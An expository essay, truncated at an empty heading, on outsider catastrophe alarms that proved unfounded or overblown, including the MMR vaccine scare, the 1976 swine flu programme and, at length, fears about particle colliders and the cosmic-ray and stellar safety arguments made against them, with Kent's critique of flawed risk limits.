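# Outsider catastrophe alarms that proved unfounded or overblown, and what they imply for AI risk

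## What makes an alarm an outsider's, and what makes it false

People outside the scientific and official bodies responsible for a question have often predicted disasters that did not come. Some warned that particle colliders would destroy the Earth, and others expected mass famine in the 1970s. An alarm is a public claim that a named activity or event will, or may well, cause grave harm on a large scale. An outsider is someone who raises an alarm without belonging to the expert community responsible for the question, whatever their standing elsewhere. Critics of new alarms, including warnings of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, sometimes point to these failed predictions, which raises the question of how much they should lower confidence in the next one.

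Any answer requires counting past alarms, which means first deciding whose alarms to include and which of them were false.

### Three kinds of outsider

An outsider may be a person with no scientific standing, an expert from another field, or a specialist in the subject who works outside the institution responsible for it.

The British scare over the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, involved both specialists and lay campaigners. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, traces the scare to a small study that Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 1998, which suggested a link between the vaccine, bowel problems and autism in twelve children. Wakefield and his colleagues were specialists outside the responsible institutions. They were medical researchers, but health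 agencies decided vaccine policy and kept recommending the vaccine. The parents and pressure groups who took up the claim mostly had no scientific standing. Paul Ehrlich, who forecast famines for the 1970s in *The Population Bomb* (1968), was an expert from another field, a biologist known for his work on butterflies rather than an agronomist.

The MMR case also shows that an alarm can pass from specialists to campaigners. Wakefield and his colleagues never claimed to have demonstrated the link conclusively, but some of the pressure groups wanted the vaccine withdrawn. The *Lancet* paper came from dissenting doctors, while most of the people who spread the scare were laypeople. The difference between specialists and campaigners probably matters for future alarms too. A specialist outside the institution may know as much as the people inside it, whereas a campaigner is usually passing on someone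 else's claim, so the failures of campaigners are weak evidence about specialists.

Insiders raise false alarms as well. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. The director of the Center for Disease Control recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole American population. The country's leading influenza and public health experts met and voted unanimously to go ahead, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million. Some of the few objections came from outside, including from consumer advocate Ralph Nader's Health Research Group, which complained that everyone was being overly alarmist. No epidemic came. Counting outsiders' false alarms without also counting insiders' therefore cannot show that being an outsider caused the errors.

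### Four verdicts on a disaster that did not come

An alarm is *unfounded* if the mechanism it claims does not exist or cannot operate. In 1977 the US Congress required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now agree that it does not do so in people, because the process in rats appears to be irrelevant to humans. As Hansen and Tickner argue, nobody could have known this in 1977. A careful person with good evidence can therefore raise an alarm that is unfounded in this sense.

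An alarm is *overblown* if it greatly overstates the size, likelihood or speed of a real hazard. The influenza alarm of 1976 fits this definition best. The virus had made people ill, but when British researchers injected six volunteers with it, only four developed symptoms, all minor.

Harm is *averted* if people prevented it by acting on the alarm. In the 1980s scientists warned that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which filters ultraviolet light, and that more skin cancer would follow. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production of those chemicals.

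A case is *unresolved* if the evidence does not yet show whether the alarm was false. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones and brain cancer as unresolved in 2013. Most reviews had found no harm from less than ten years of use, but many chronic diseases take longer than that to appear, and a few small studies of long-term users had reported a slightly raised risk of certain tumours. The classification holds only as of its date, because later evidence may change it.

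An alarm can be right about a hazard but overstate its extent. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because a 1996 US government assessment found damage to sensitive high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. The same assessment found that most forest ecosystems were not then known to have suffered, so someone who had predicted the death of forests in general would have overstated the damage.

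Lists of false alarms often include cases that were averted or remain unresolved. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation or unfounded scares, and checked each against scientific reviews. The risk was real in about a third of them, and the evidence was uncertain or disputed in another third. They admit that their sorting involves judgement, and their chapter belongs to a series written to draw lessons from neglected warnings, so a less sympathetic reader might classify many of the cases differently. But some of the errors they found are clear, such as counting ozone depletion as a false alarm.

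Unresolved cases get counted as false alarms because people mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety, which is much harder to get. The International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence that a substance does not cause cancer in humans before classing it as "probably not carcinogenic". It had put only one substance in that class when Hansen and Tickner wrote.

Averted cases end up there for a different reason, which many people call the prevention paradox. When precautions work, the harm they prevented is invisible, so the alarm looks needless afterwards. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." His example was a critic of his paper on pandemic policy, who had cited the ozone warnings as a predicted disaster that never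 happened.

(The phrase has an older meaning in epidemiology. Geoffrey Rose used it for the observation, which *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* also describes, that a measure of great benefit to a population may offer little to each person who takes part.)

The newer sense spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. Christian Drosten, a leading German virologist, was already applying it to Germany in April 2020. He said that the restrictions had worked and that people now thought the government had overreacted, according to Business Insider's *Germany's coronavirus lead said the country's restrictions worked so well* (2020). By December Lothar Wieler, the head of Germany's public health agency, was blaming the high number of new cases on the same effect. He said success in the spring had led many people to doubt that the virus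 was severe, or that it existed, and to stop taking precautions seriously, according to Reuters' *Germany is victim of early COVID-19 success, RKI chief says* (2020). Germany therefore faced the virus a second time with less caution, which most averted disasters never allow, though the comparison is imperfect because winter favours respiratory viruses anyway.

The paradox also lets anyone whose prediction fails claim that the warning prevented the disaster. Calling a disaster "averted" therefore requires evidence that people acted on a scale and at a time that could have made the difference, and an independent reason to expect harm if they hadn't. The ozone case meets this standard, but the influenza alarm of 1976 does not. The vaccine reached only about 40 million of 200 million Americans before the government suspended the programme over reports of a rare neurological disease, and the virus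 did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. In other cases, above all the Y2K computer bug, people still dispute whether the repairs prevented the harm or the harm was never coming.

### Counting warnings against events

Even if every case had a settled verdict, the failures could look frequent or rare depending on what we divide them by. Forecasters use a two-by-two table for this, and EUMeTrain's *What is a contingency table?* calls its four cells hits, false alarms, misses and correct non-events. Here is one with invented numbers for 1,000 new activities that might have caused a disaster.

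| | Disaster followed | No disaster followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 60 (hits) | 90 (false alarms) | 150 |
| Nobody warned | 40 (misses) | 810 (correct non-events) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that were false, here 90 out of 150, or 60%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of occasions without a disaster that drew a warning, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. A critic who says that most warnings were wrong and a defender who says that harmless activities seldom drew a warning are both right about this table.

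Even specialists mix up the terms "false alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio." Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, but they defined it as the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, which is the ratio. In 2009 *Weather and Forecasting* printed a corrigendum titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

The false alarm ratio is the more useful figure for someone who has just heard a warning, because it counts only the cases in which a warning was given. But it depends heavily on how rare the disaster is. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 activities were dangerous, and that the people giving warnings still caught 60% of the dangerous activities and wrongly warned about 10% of the harmless ones. They would have 6 hits and 99 false alarms, and the false alarm ratio would rise from 60% to 94%. A high ratio can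 therefore result from the rarity of the disaster as well as from bad judgement.

Real forecasts show the same thing. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, of the US Army Signal Corps, made 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. He was right 96.6% of the time. His false alarm ratio, the share of his tornado forecasts that were wrong, was 72%, while his false alarm rate, the share of cases without a tornado in which he forecast one, works out at 2.6%. Someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases but would have warned nobody. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, call this the accuracy paradox and conclude that we must distinguish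 forecasts that merely succeed from forecasts that show skill. Likewise, if catastrophes are rare, someone who dismisses every alarm will have an excellent record without knowing anything about the particular cases.

The ratio has other weaknesses. A forecaster can lower it by warning less often, at the risk of more misses, as the definitions in EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* show. It also depends on what counts as the event. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of American tornado warnings over the previous five years were false alarms. But the National Weather Service counts a warning as false unless a tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force, even if one touches down just outside it. Alarms about catastrophe rarely have such precise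 boundaries, so whoever counts the false ones has to set the boundaries afterwards.

Trainor and his colleagues mainly wanted to know whether false alarms make people stop listening. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found no such effect. In their own survey, a county's false alarm ratio predicted how people responded to tornado warnings, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This finding is about behavior, and it leaves open how much less people ought to believe the next warning.

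A worse problem with the table is that nobody can complete it for outsiders' alarms. Glahn (2005) observed that even for tornado warnings the fourth cell, no warning and no event, is unknown. Nobody keeps a register of harmless activities that could have frightened someone but didn't. Without that number, historians of failed alarms cannot estimate the false alarm rate. They can calculate only the false alarm ratio, and only from the alarms somebody thought worth recording.

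A *base rate* is the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. In the invented table, the base rate of disaster is 10% among all the activities and 40% among those that drew a warning. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate, and choosing it is often the hardest step. The MMR scare belongs with alarms about vaccines, alarms that began in a leading medical journal, and alarms that rested on one study of twelve children. There is no reason to expect these three classes to have the same base rate.

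The influenza planners of 1976 had a base rate too, and it misled them. As far as they knew, every new strain of influenza had caused a major epidemic. They also had a theory that major epidemics came every eleven years, based on only three, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Their reference class was relevant but contained very few cases, and the new strain in 1976 did not cause a major epidemic.

Physical theory and astronomical observation can settle an alarm only if it concerns a process that already occurs in nature. Comparing people who prepared with people who did not can distinguish averted harm from a false alarm, but only if enough people did nothing. A prediction with a date fails if the date passes without the disaster, though the same disaster could still happen later. A study that counts many alarms can produce a base rate, but it cannot settle any single alarm.

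## Particle colliders: physical theory and the evidence of cosmic rays

Particle accelerators drive protons or heavier atomic nuclei to almost the speed of light, and colliders smash two beams of them together head-on. Several people have feared that one of these machines would destroy the Earth. Physicists could check that fear against the evidence of cosmic rays, though the check needed more care than it first seemed to. Cosmic rays are mostly protons and other nuclei from space. They have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and the fastest carry far more energy than any machine has given a particle.

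### From the Bevalac to the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists raised the earliest of these worries, and the public heard almost nothing of it. In 1974 Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that nuclear matter under enough pressure might change into a denser state, perhaps one more stable than ordinary nuclei. At a conference that year, someone asked what would happen if such matter could also grow by absorbing its surroundings. The question was somewhat urgent because Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California was starting up the Bevalac, an accelerator that compressed nuclei by firing them at a target. Kapusta (2008) recalls in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that, by simple estimates, the new matter would fill the Earth within seconds.

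In January 1978 the laboratory convened a committee of seven scientists, including Lee. After a day and a half they all agreed that the Bevalac would not create such matter. Such matter could grow only if it was both more stable than any known nucleus and electrically neutral, since a positive charge would repel other nuclei. Particles of similar energy had also bombarded the Moon for billions of years without setting off such growth. By then the Bevalac had been running with lighter nuclei for about three years. According to Kapusta, the committee's one-page report never circulated widely.

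The next episode, which reached the newspapers, began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. After *Scientific American* described the project, a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to the magazine. He had studied physics and worked as a radiation safety officer, but he was not a particle physicist. At that point he was asking a question more than raising an alarm. His calculations indicated that RHIC could not make a miniature black hole, but he said they might be wrong and asked whether the collider was certain not to make one.

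The magazine printed the letter in July with a reply from Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek dismissed the black hole as incredible. But he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter, though he thought they were also unlikely to cause a disaster. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law review article about the collider disputes, traces the strangelet scare to this attempt at reassurance. Within weeks *The Sunday Times* of London ran an article titled "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

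Fears about black holes returned in 2008, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, prepared to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Wagner and Luis Sancho, who described himself as an author and researcher on the theory of time, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. Both are best counted as lay campaigners, though Wagner knew some physics. Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his work on chaos theory, was an expert from another field. He argued from his own reading of general relativity that tiny black holes would not evaporate. Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, came closest to being a specialist outside CERN. He argued that CERN's safety case had overlooked the possibility that black holes could live long enough to grow and give off dangerous amounts of radiation.

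These four warned of dangers that physicists had already raised and then judged negligible, and the dispute was mostly about whether to trust that judgement. Physicists had proposed abnormal nuclear matter and strangelets. They had also published the two ideas behind the LHC scare, that gravity might become strong at very short distances and that tiny black holes might not always evaporate. Johnson describes one exception, a scenario that seems to have come almost entirely from a layman. Alan Gillis, a blogger, feared that the liquid helium cooling the LHC's magnets would explode as ultracold rubidium had done in experiments. Two CERN theorists replied that helium is too different from rubidium.

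### What would have had to happen

A black hole forms when enough mass fits into a small enough space that nothing can escape its gravity. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and two other Brookhaven reviewers checked whether a RHIC collision could do this by calculating 2GM/Rc², which must reach 1 for a black hole to form. Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the mass, R is the size of the region and c is the speed of light. They got 10⁻²², even when they assumed that all the energy of a collision was packed into the smallest region they could justify.

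The LHC needed a separate answer because of theories in which space has extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. In these theories gravity strengthens much faster than usual at short distances and might become strong in collisions of about one TeV. (A TeV is a trillion electronvolts, roughly a thousand times the energy in a proton's mass.) Quarks, the particles inside protons, might then form a black hole when they collide.

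The black hole would have to survive to do harm. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes should radiate and shrink, and one this small ought to vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. No experiment had detected this radiation by 2008, but quantum mechanics gives a more general reason to expect rapid decay. A heavy object decays unless some conserved property prevents it, and a black hole made from quarks would have no such property that ordinary matter lacks. A black hole that did survive would fly off into space unless it moved more slowly than the Earth's escape velocity, 11 kilometres per second. If it stayed, it would sink into the Earth's interior and absorb nuclei one at a time. Eventually its pull would extend over many atoms at once, and matter would flow into it like a fluid.

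The strangelet scenario depends on a different instability, that of ordinary nuclei. Protons and neutrons consist of two light kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays within about a nanosecond. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that matter with all three kinds in roughly equal numbers might nevertheless be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into it on their own, because many of their quarks would have to change into strange quarks at the same moment.

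A negatively charged strangelet could convert ordinary nuclei into strange matter. It would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb some of its protons and neutrons, releasing energy. The absorbed protons would make the strangelet positive, so it would capture electrons until it was negative again, then attract the next nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth once it had begun. A positively charged strangelet would instead repel nuclei and surround itself with electrons, like an unusual atom.

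Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists five conditions for a strangelet disaster at RHIC, all of which must hold:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. There is a range of negatively charged strangelets that are stable.
3. RHIC's gold collisions can produce negatively charged strangelets that last long enough to matter.
4. Such a strangelet survives the further collisions that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
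5. It then fuses with nuclei to make larger negative strangelets, in a runaway reaction that eventually consumes the Earth.

Kent notes that physicists generally find the arguments against conditions 1 to 3 convincing, but that if those three held, conditions 4 and 5 would be plausible too. The five conditions are therefore not independent safeguards, and nearly all the protection comes from the first three.

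Searches have found no stable strange matter, and rough calculations suggest it is unlikely to exist. Negatively charged strange matter is even less likely. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, giving it a positive charge. Strong enough forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but the same forces would tend to break the matter apart.

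The third obstacle is production. Strangelets are cold and dense, while collisions of heavy nuclei are extremely hot, and physicists have compared making a strangelet this way to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Jaffe and colleagues also estimated the probability, based on how often particles stick together in lower-energy collisions. Each additional proton or neutron made a cluster about 50 times rarer, and they assumed that each additional strange quark would make it another 5 times rarer. A negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would contain 22 strange quarks. Starting from a nucleus of two particles, which is common, making one requires adding 18 particles and 22 strange quarks, which would happen in about one in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of producing a strangelet in that time was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This estimate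 extrapolates a model far beyond the clusters anyone has counted. But it also assumes that every such cluster would turn into strange matter, which certainly overstates the chance, and it could be too low by a factor of a trillion trillion without becoming worrying.

Vacuum decay would destroy much more than the Earth. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice, and the state around us may not have the lowest energy. A violent enough collision might then create a bubble of a lower-energy state. Forming the bubble's wall takes energy, while its interior releases energy. Because volume grows faster than surface area, a small bubble would collapse, but one above a certain size would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Theory suggests that RHIC's collisions were much too weak to start this,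 but Jaffe and colleagues did not think theory alone could rule it out, so they relied on evidence from cosmic rays.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Two protons that collide with a given energy behave the same way whether a machine or a distant star accelerated them. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have caused it long ago. To make the comparison, we need to know how energetic a cosmic ray must be to match a collider.

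In a collider the two protons have equal and opposite momentum, so all their energy is available to make new particles. At the LHC's design energy of 7 TeV per proton, that is 14 TeV. A cosmic ray usually hits something practically at rest, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy available for new particles comes from a quantity that is the same for every observer, the total energy squared minus the total momentum squared. Take a proton with energy E and momentum p that hits another proton of mass m at rest, in units where the speed of light is 1:

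(available energy)² = (E + m)² − p² = 2mE + 2m²

The second step uses the relation E² − p² = m², which holds for any particle. At high energies the last term is negligible, so

E ≈ (available energy)² / 2m

A proton's mass is 0.938 GeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV). To match the LHC's 14,000 GeV collisions, a cosmic-ray proton needs about 10⁸ GeV, or 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which is about 15,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC's beam. At RHIC, each pair of colliding protons or neutrons has 200 GeV, so by the same formula a matching cosmic ray needs about 20 TeV per proton or neutron.

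A cosmic ray hitting the Earth needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the energy of an LHC collision, and detectors have recorded rays of about 10²⁰. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's official assessment, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated how many rays above the 10¹⁷ threshold have hit the Earth. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them hit each square centimetre every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and its age 4.5 billion years, so it has received more than 3 × 10²². About 10¹⁷ collisions in total were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, with its larger surface, has been through about a billion.

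The argument is simplest for vacuum decay, because it doesn't matter where a bubble starts or how fast the debris is moving. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used it in 1983, when RHIC was still a proposal. Jaffe and colleagues updated their estimate and found that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have taken place close enough and long enough ago to have affected us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that the machine would trigger a decay. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, so the limit for gold collisions is weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

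The Moon is the best natural test of the strangelet risk because it has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to block cosmic rays. Over five billion years, cosmic rays have caused about 2 × 10²² collisions between iron nuclei there at RHIC's energy. The rarer collisions between gold-like nuclei and iron still total about 2 × 10¹⁷, a million times RHIC's planned total, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

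The speed of the debris matters here, because a strangelet from a lunar collision might move so fast that nuclei in the soil would break it up before it stopped, whereas one from RHIC might be slow enough to survive. Three CERN theorists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, tried to avoid this problem by counting collisions between pairs of cosmic rays in space, some of which leave their debris almost at rest. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and convert them to strange matter, and each conversion would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. But this argument is also incomplete, because a strangelet might last long enough to do damage at RHIC and still decay long before it reached a star.

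The limits on the risk therefore vary with the assumptions. Kent quotes figures based on the Moon's survival that range from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ for ten years of running RHIC, and the upper end would not be reassuring on its own. Jaffe and colleagues relied more on such limits in the first version of their paper, but later based their case mainly on the physics of strangelets and used the Moon as supporting evidence. That order seems right, though it means the conclusion about strangelets depends more on theory than the conclusion about vacuum decay does.

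### How dense stars closed the gap for black holes

The problem with speed is worse for black holes. At the LHC the colliding quarks come from opposite directions, and a few black holes might emerge slowly enough for the Earth to hold them. A black hole from a cosmic-ray collision would keep the cosmic ray's forward momentum. If it were as heavy as the heaviest black hole the LHC could produce, its energy of motion would be more than 7,000 times the energy of its mass, and it would cross the Earth in about a twenty-fifth of a second. The Earth might have survived only because such black holes pass straight through it, in which case its survival would not show that a slow one is harmless.

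Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap, starting with electrically charged black holes. Most of the black holes would be charged because quarks are, and charged objects steadily lose energy as they pass through matter. The Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Both should have collected a great many by now, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun appears to rule out any danger from charged black holes.

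A neutral black hole is harder to exclude. Because it would interact with matter only through gravity, it would hit something about once on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge without also evaporating, since both follow from similar quantum effects. They assumed anyway that such black holes could exist, and looked for denser targets. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs the Sun's mass into a volume like the Earth's, and a neutron star packs a similar mass into a ball about 10 kilometres in radius.

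They made pessimistic assumptions throughout, taking the fastest possible black hole growth in the Earth and the slowest in stars. For the Earth, they assumed that some black holes do get caught and that each one absorbs whole every nucleus it captures. For stars, they also assumed the fewest black holes. For example, they allowed for the possibility that all high-energy cosmic rays are iron nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons of the same energy because iron shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, leaving less for each collision. Even so, a suitable white dwarf would catch more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

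A black hole's growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, higher-dimensional form to the familiar one. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the radius of an atom), a black hole could not grow significantly inside the Earth within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would have consumed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies whatever the distance. The table shows Giddings and Mangano's estimates by the total number of space and time dimensions, of which we ordinarily notice four.

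| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5, in the most dangerous version | about 300,000 years | decades or less (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | about 1,000 years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

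Only the first two rows describe a danger to the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, and a black hole would destroy white dwarfs fastest in those same cases. In the late stages of growth, a black hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth.

A white dwarf can serve as evidence only if it is about as massive as the Sun or more, since black holes would escape a lighter one, and if its magnetic field is weak enough to let cosmic rays reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano list eight that qualify, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. The evidence is weakest for seven dimensions, where the star must be heavier than 1.1 Suns and older than a few hundred million years. At most two of the eight meet both conditions, and another measurement of one of them had given a lower mass. But with seven dimensions the Earth would last for billions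 of years in any case, so the safety argument depends little on those two stars.

Neutron stars provide a second check. Their magnetic fields are so strong that cosmic rays lose much of their energy before they land. But many neutron stars orbit close to an ordinary star. A cosmic ray can hit that companion and make a neutral black hole, which can pass through the magnetic field and reach the neutron star. If there are seven dimensions or fewer, a black hole that reached the core would destroy the neutron star within about 50 years. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from white dwarfs, because too few black holes would form for the check to work if the most energetic cosmic rays were nearly all heavy nuclei. Giddings and Mangano thought that unlikely but could not exclude it.

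Plaga's paper, which appeared later in 2008, was an attack on this analysis, and the two physicists replied that his scenario was inconsistent.

White dwarfs also avoid a problem with using our own survival as evidence. Anyone who looks will find the Earth intact, however dangerous cosmic rays are, because nobody would have survived its destruction. But if black holes had been destroying distant white dwarfs, people would still be here to notice that the old ones were missing.

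### The official conclusions, and what safe operation has added

Jaffe and colleagues concluded that well-established physical laws firmly rule out all three catastrophes at RHIC, and saw no reason to delay the collider. CERN's first review of the LHC, in 2003, found no basis for any conceivable threat. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this in 2008. They concluded that stable, neutral black holes either cannot exist, given that dense stars have survived, or would grow too slowly to do harm during the solar system's lifetime.

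By then, RHIC had also produced several years of results. The mixture of particles from its collisions matched what a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees would be expected to produce. Tens of billions of degrees are enough to break up an ordinary nucleus, and a strangelet should be about as fragile. The LHC would be at least as hot and would spread the protons and neutrons more thinly, so Ellis and colleagues expected it to be even less likely to make strangelets. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model described the results. That supported using iron collisions on the Moon as a stand-in for gold collisions in the laboratory.

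On this evidence, the collider alarms were unfounded. The warnings did not avert any harm either, since the laboratories responded with reports and then ran the machines as planned.

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000 and ran for about 25 years. The LHC made its first proton collisions in 2009 and has since reached 13.6 TeV, just short of its design energy. As of October 2026, neither collider has caused damage outside its tunnels. The LHC's experiments have searched for microscopic black holes and found none.

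Years of collider operation have added very few collisions to those cosmic rays had already produced. CERN planned about 2 × 10¹⁷ for the two main detectors, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the number the Earth had already received from cosmic rays. But the collider collisions took place under exactly the conditions that cosmic rays could not reproduce, with the right nuclei and with some of the debris almost at rest. A fast runaway reaction of the kind people imagined at the Bevalac, which would have consumed the Earth in seconds, would have happened by now. For fast catastrophes, years of operation therefore close the gap in the cosmic-ray evidence directly, without assumptions about how strangelets break up in lunar soil.

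The LHC's years of operation without disaster do almost nothing to rule out a slow one. If there are six dimensions, a stable black hole would need tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth even on the most pessimistic assumptions, and one that the LHC had made in 2010 would still be far too small to notice. The evidence against that possibility is still Hawking's theory that black holes evaporate and the survival of white dwarfs struck by cosmic rays, as it was in 2008.

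The absence of a catastrophe is also poor evidence that a risk was tiny. If the LHC had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, it would still have had about an 85% chance of getting through its first sixteen years without one. Only the earlier physical arguments can support the claim that the risk was billions of times smaller than 1% a year.

Safe operation at one energy also does not show that a more powerful collider would be safe. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the black hole analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider. By the formula above, a cosmic ray would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts to match it. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays well above that energy, but those that match the proposed collider are roughly 2,500 times rarer than those that match the LHC, so they provide far fewer natural tests.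 Sokolov and Pshirkov report that they can still exclude stable black holes with an electric charge.

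## How far the collider safety reviews could be trusted

The colliders were safe, but some of the first published reasons for believing this were wrong. In 1999 physicists misread their own figures on strangelets, and within two years new theories had undercut their first argument about black holes. Wagner and the other campaigners were mistaken about the danger, but anyone who accepted the early reassurances without question was also relying on faulty reasoning.

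### The mistake in the strangelet figures

In 1999, Jaffe and colleagues reported on strangelets for Brookhaven, as did the CERN theorists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz in a separate report. The CERN group argued from the rarity of supernovae that running RHIC for ten years had less than a 1 in 50 million (2 × 10⁻⁸) chance of quickly destroying the Earth. They concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

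Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that the limit does not show that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. That period is 50 million runs of ten years each. If the risk were as high as the limit allows, those runs would cause one disaster on average, and the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%. The limit shows only that a disaster very early in the 500 million years is unlikely.

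Jaffe and colleagues made a similar mistake in the first version of their paper, which described the CERN limit as 100 million times lower than safety required. A limit 100 million times higher would allow two disasters every ten years on average, so RHIC would have counted as safe even with a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. They also calculated their own limits from the survival of the Moon, and wrote that one of these, about 1 in 10,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error".

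In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at what had confused them. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. So the Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one dangerous strangelet there on average, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or about 37%. Its survival is therefore hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

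After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the reassuring descriptions. In their second version, they tightened the limits by a factor of about ten and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent also told the CERN group in January 2000 that they had misstated their result, but he reports no correction. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the uncorrected version of its own review. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of that version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

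How much the mistake mattered depends on how small such a risk needs to be. Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion. The CERN limit allows 120 deaths on average, and the weakest of the revised Brookhaven limits allows 60,000. He doubted that RHIC would have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rujula called this multiplication "absurd". But British rules on radioactive waste already required a risk below one in a million per year for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent calculated that being equally strict about killing everyone would mean keeping the risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser test, which would accept an artificial risk smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. The CERN limit, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, is borderline even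 by that test. Kent also objected that an unavoidable natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit, not a forecast. The risk could be zero, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is right. He disputed the claim that the astronomical limits were reassuring enough by themselves. Without that claim, the case for RHIC's safety rested mainly on arguments from the physics of strangelets, and Kent did not try to judge how strong those arguments were.

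### Why the black hole argument had to change

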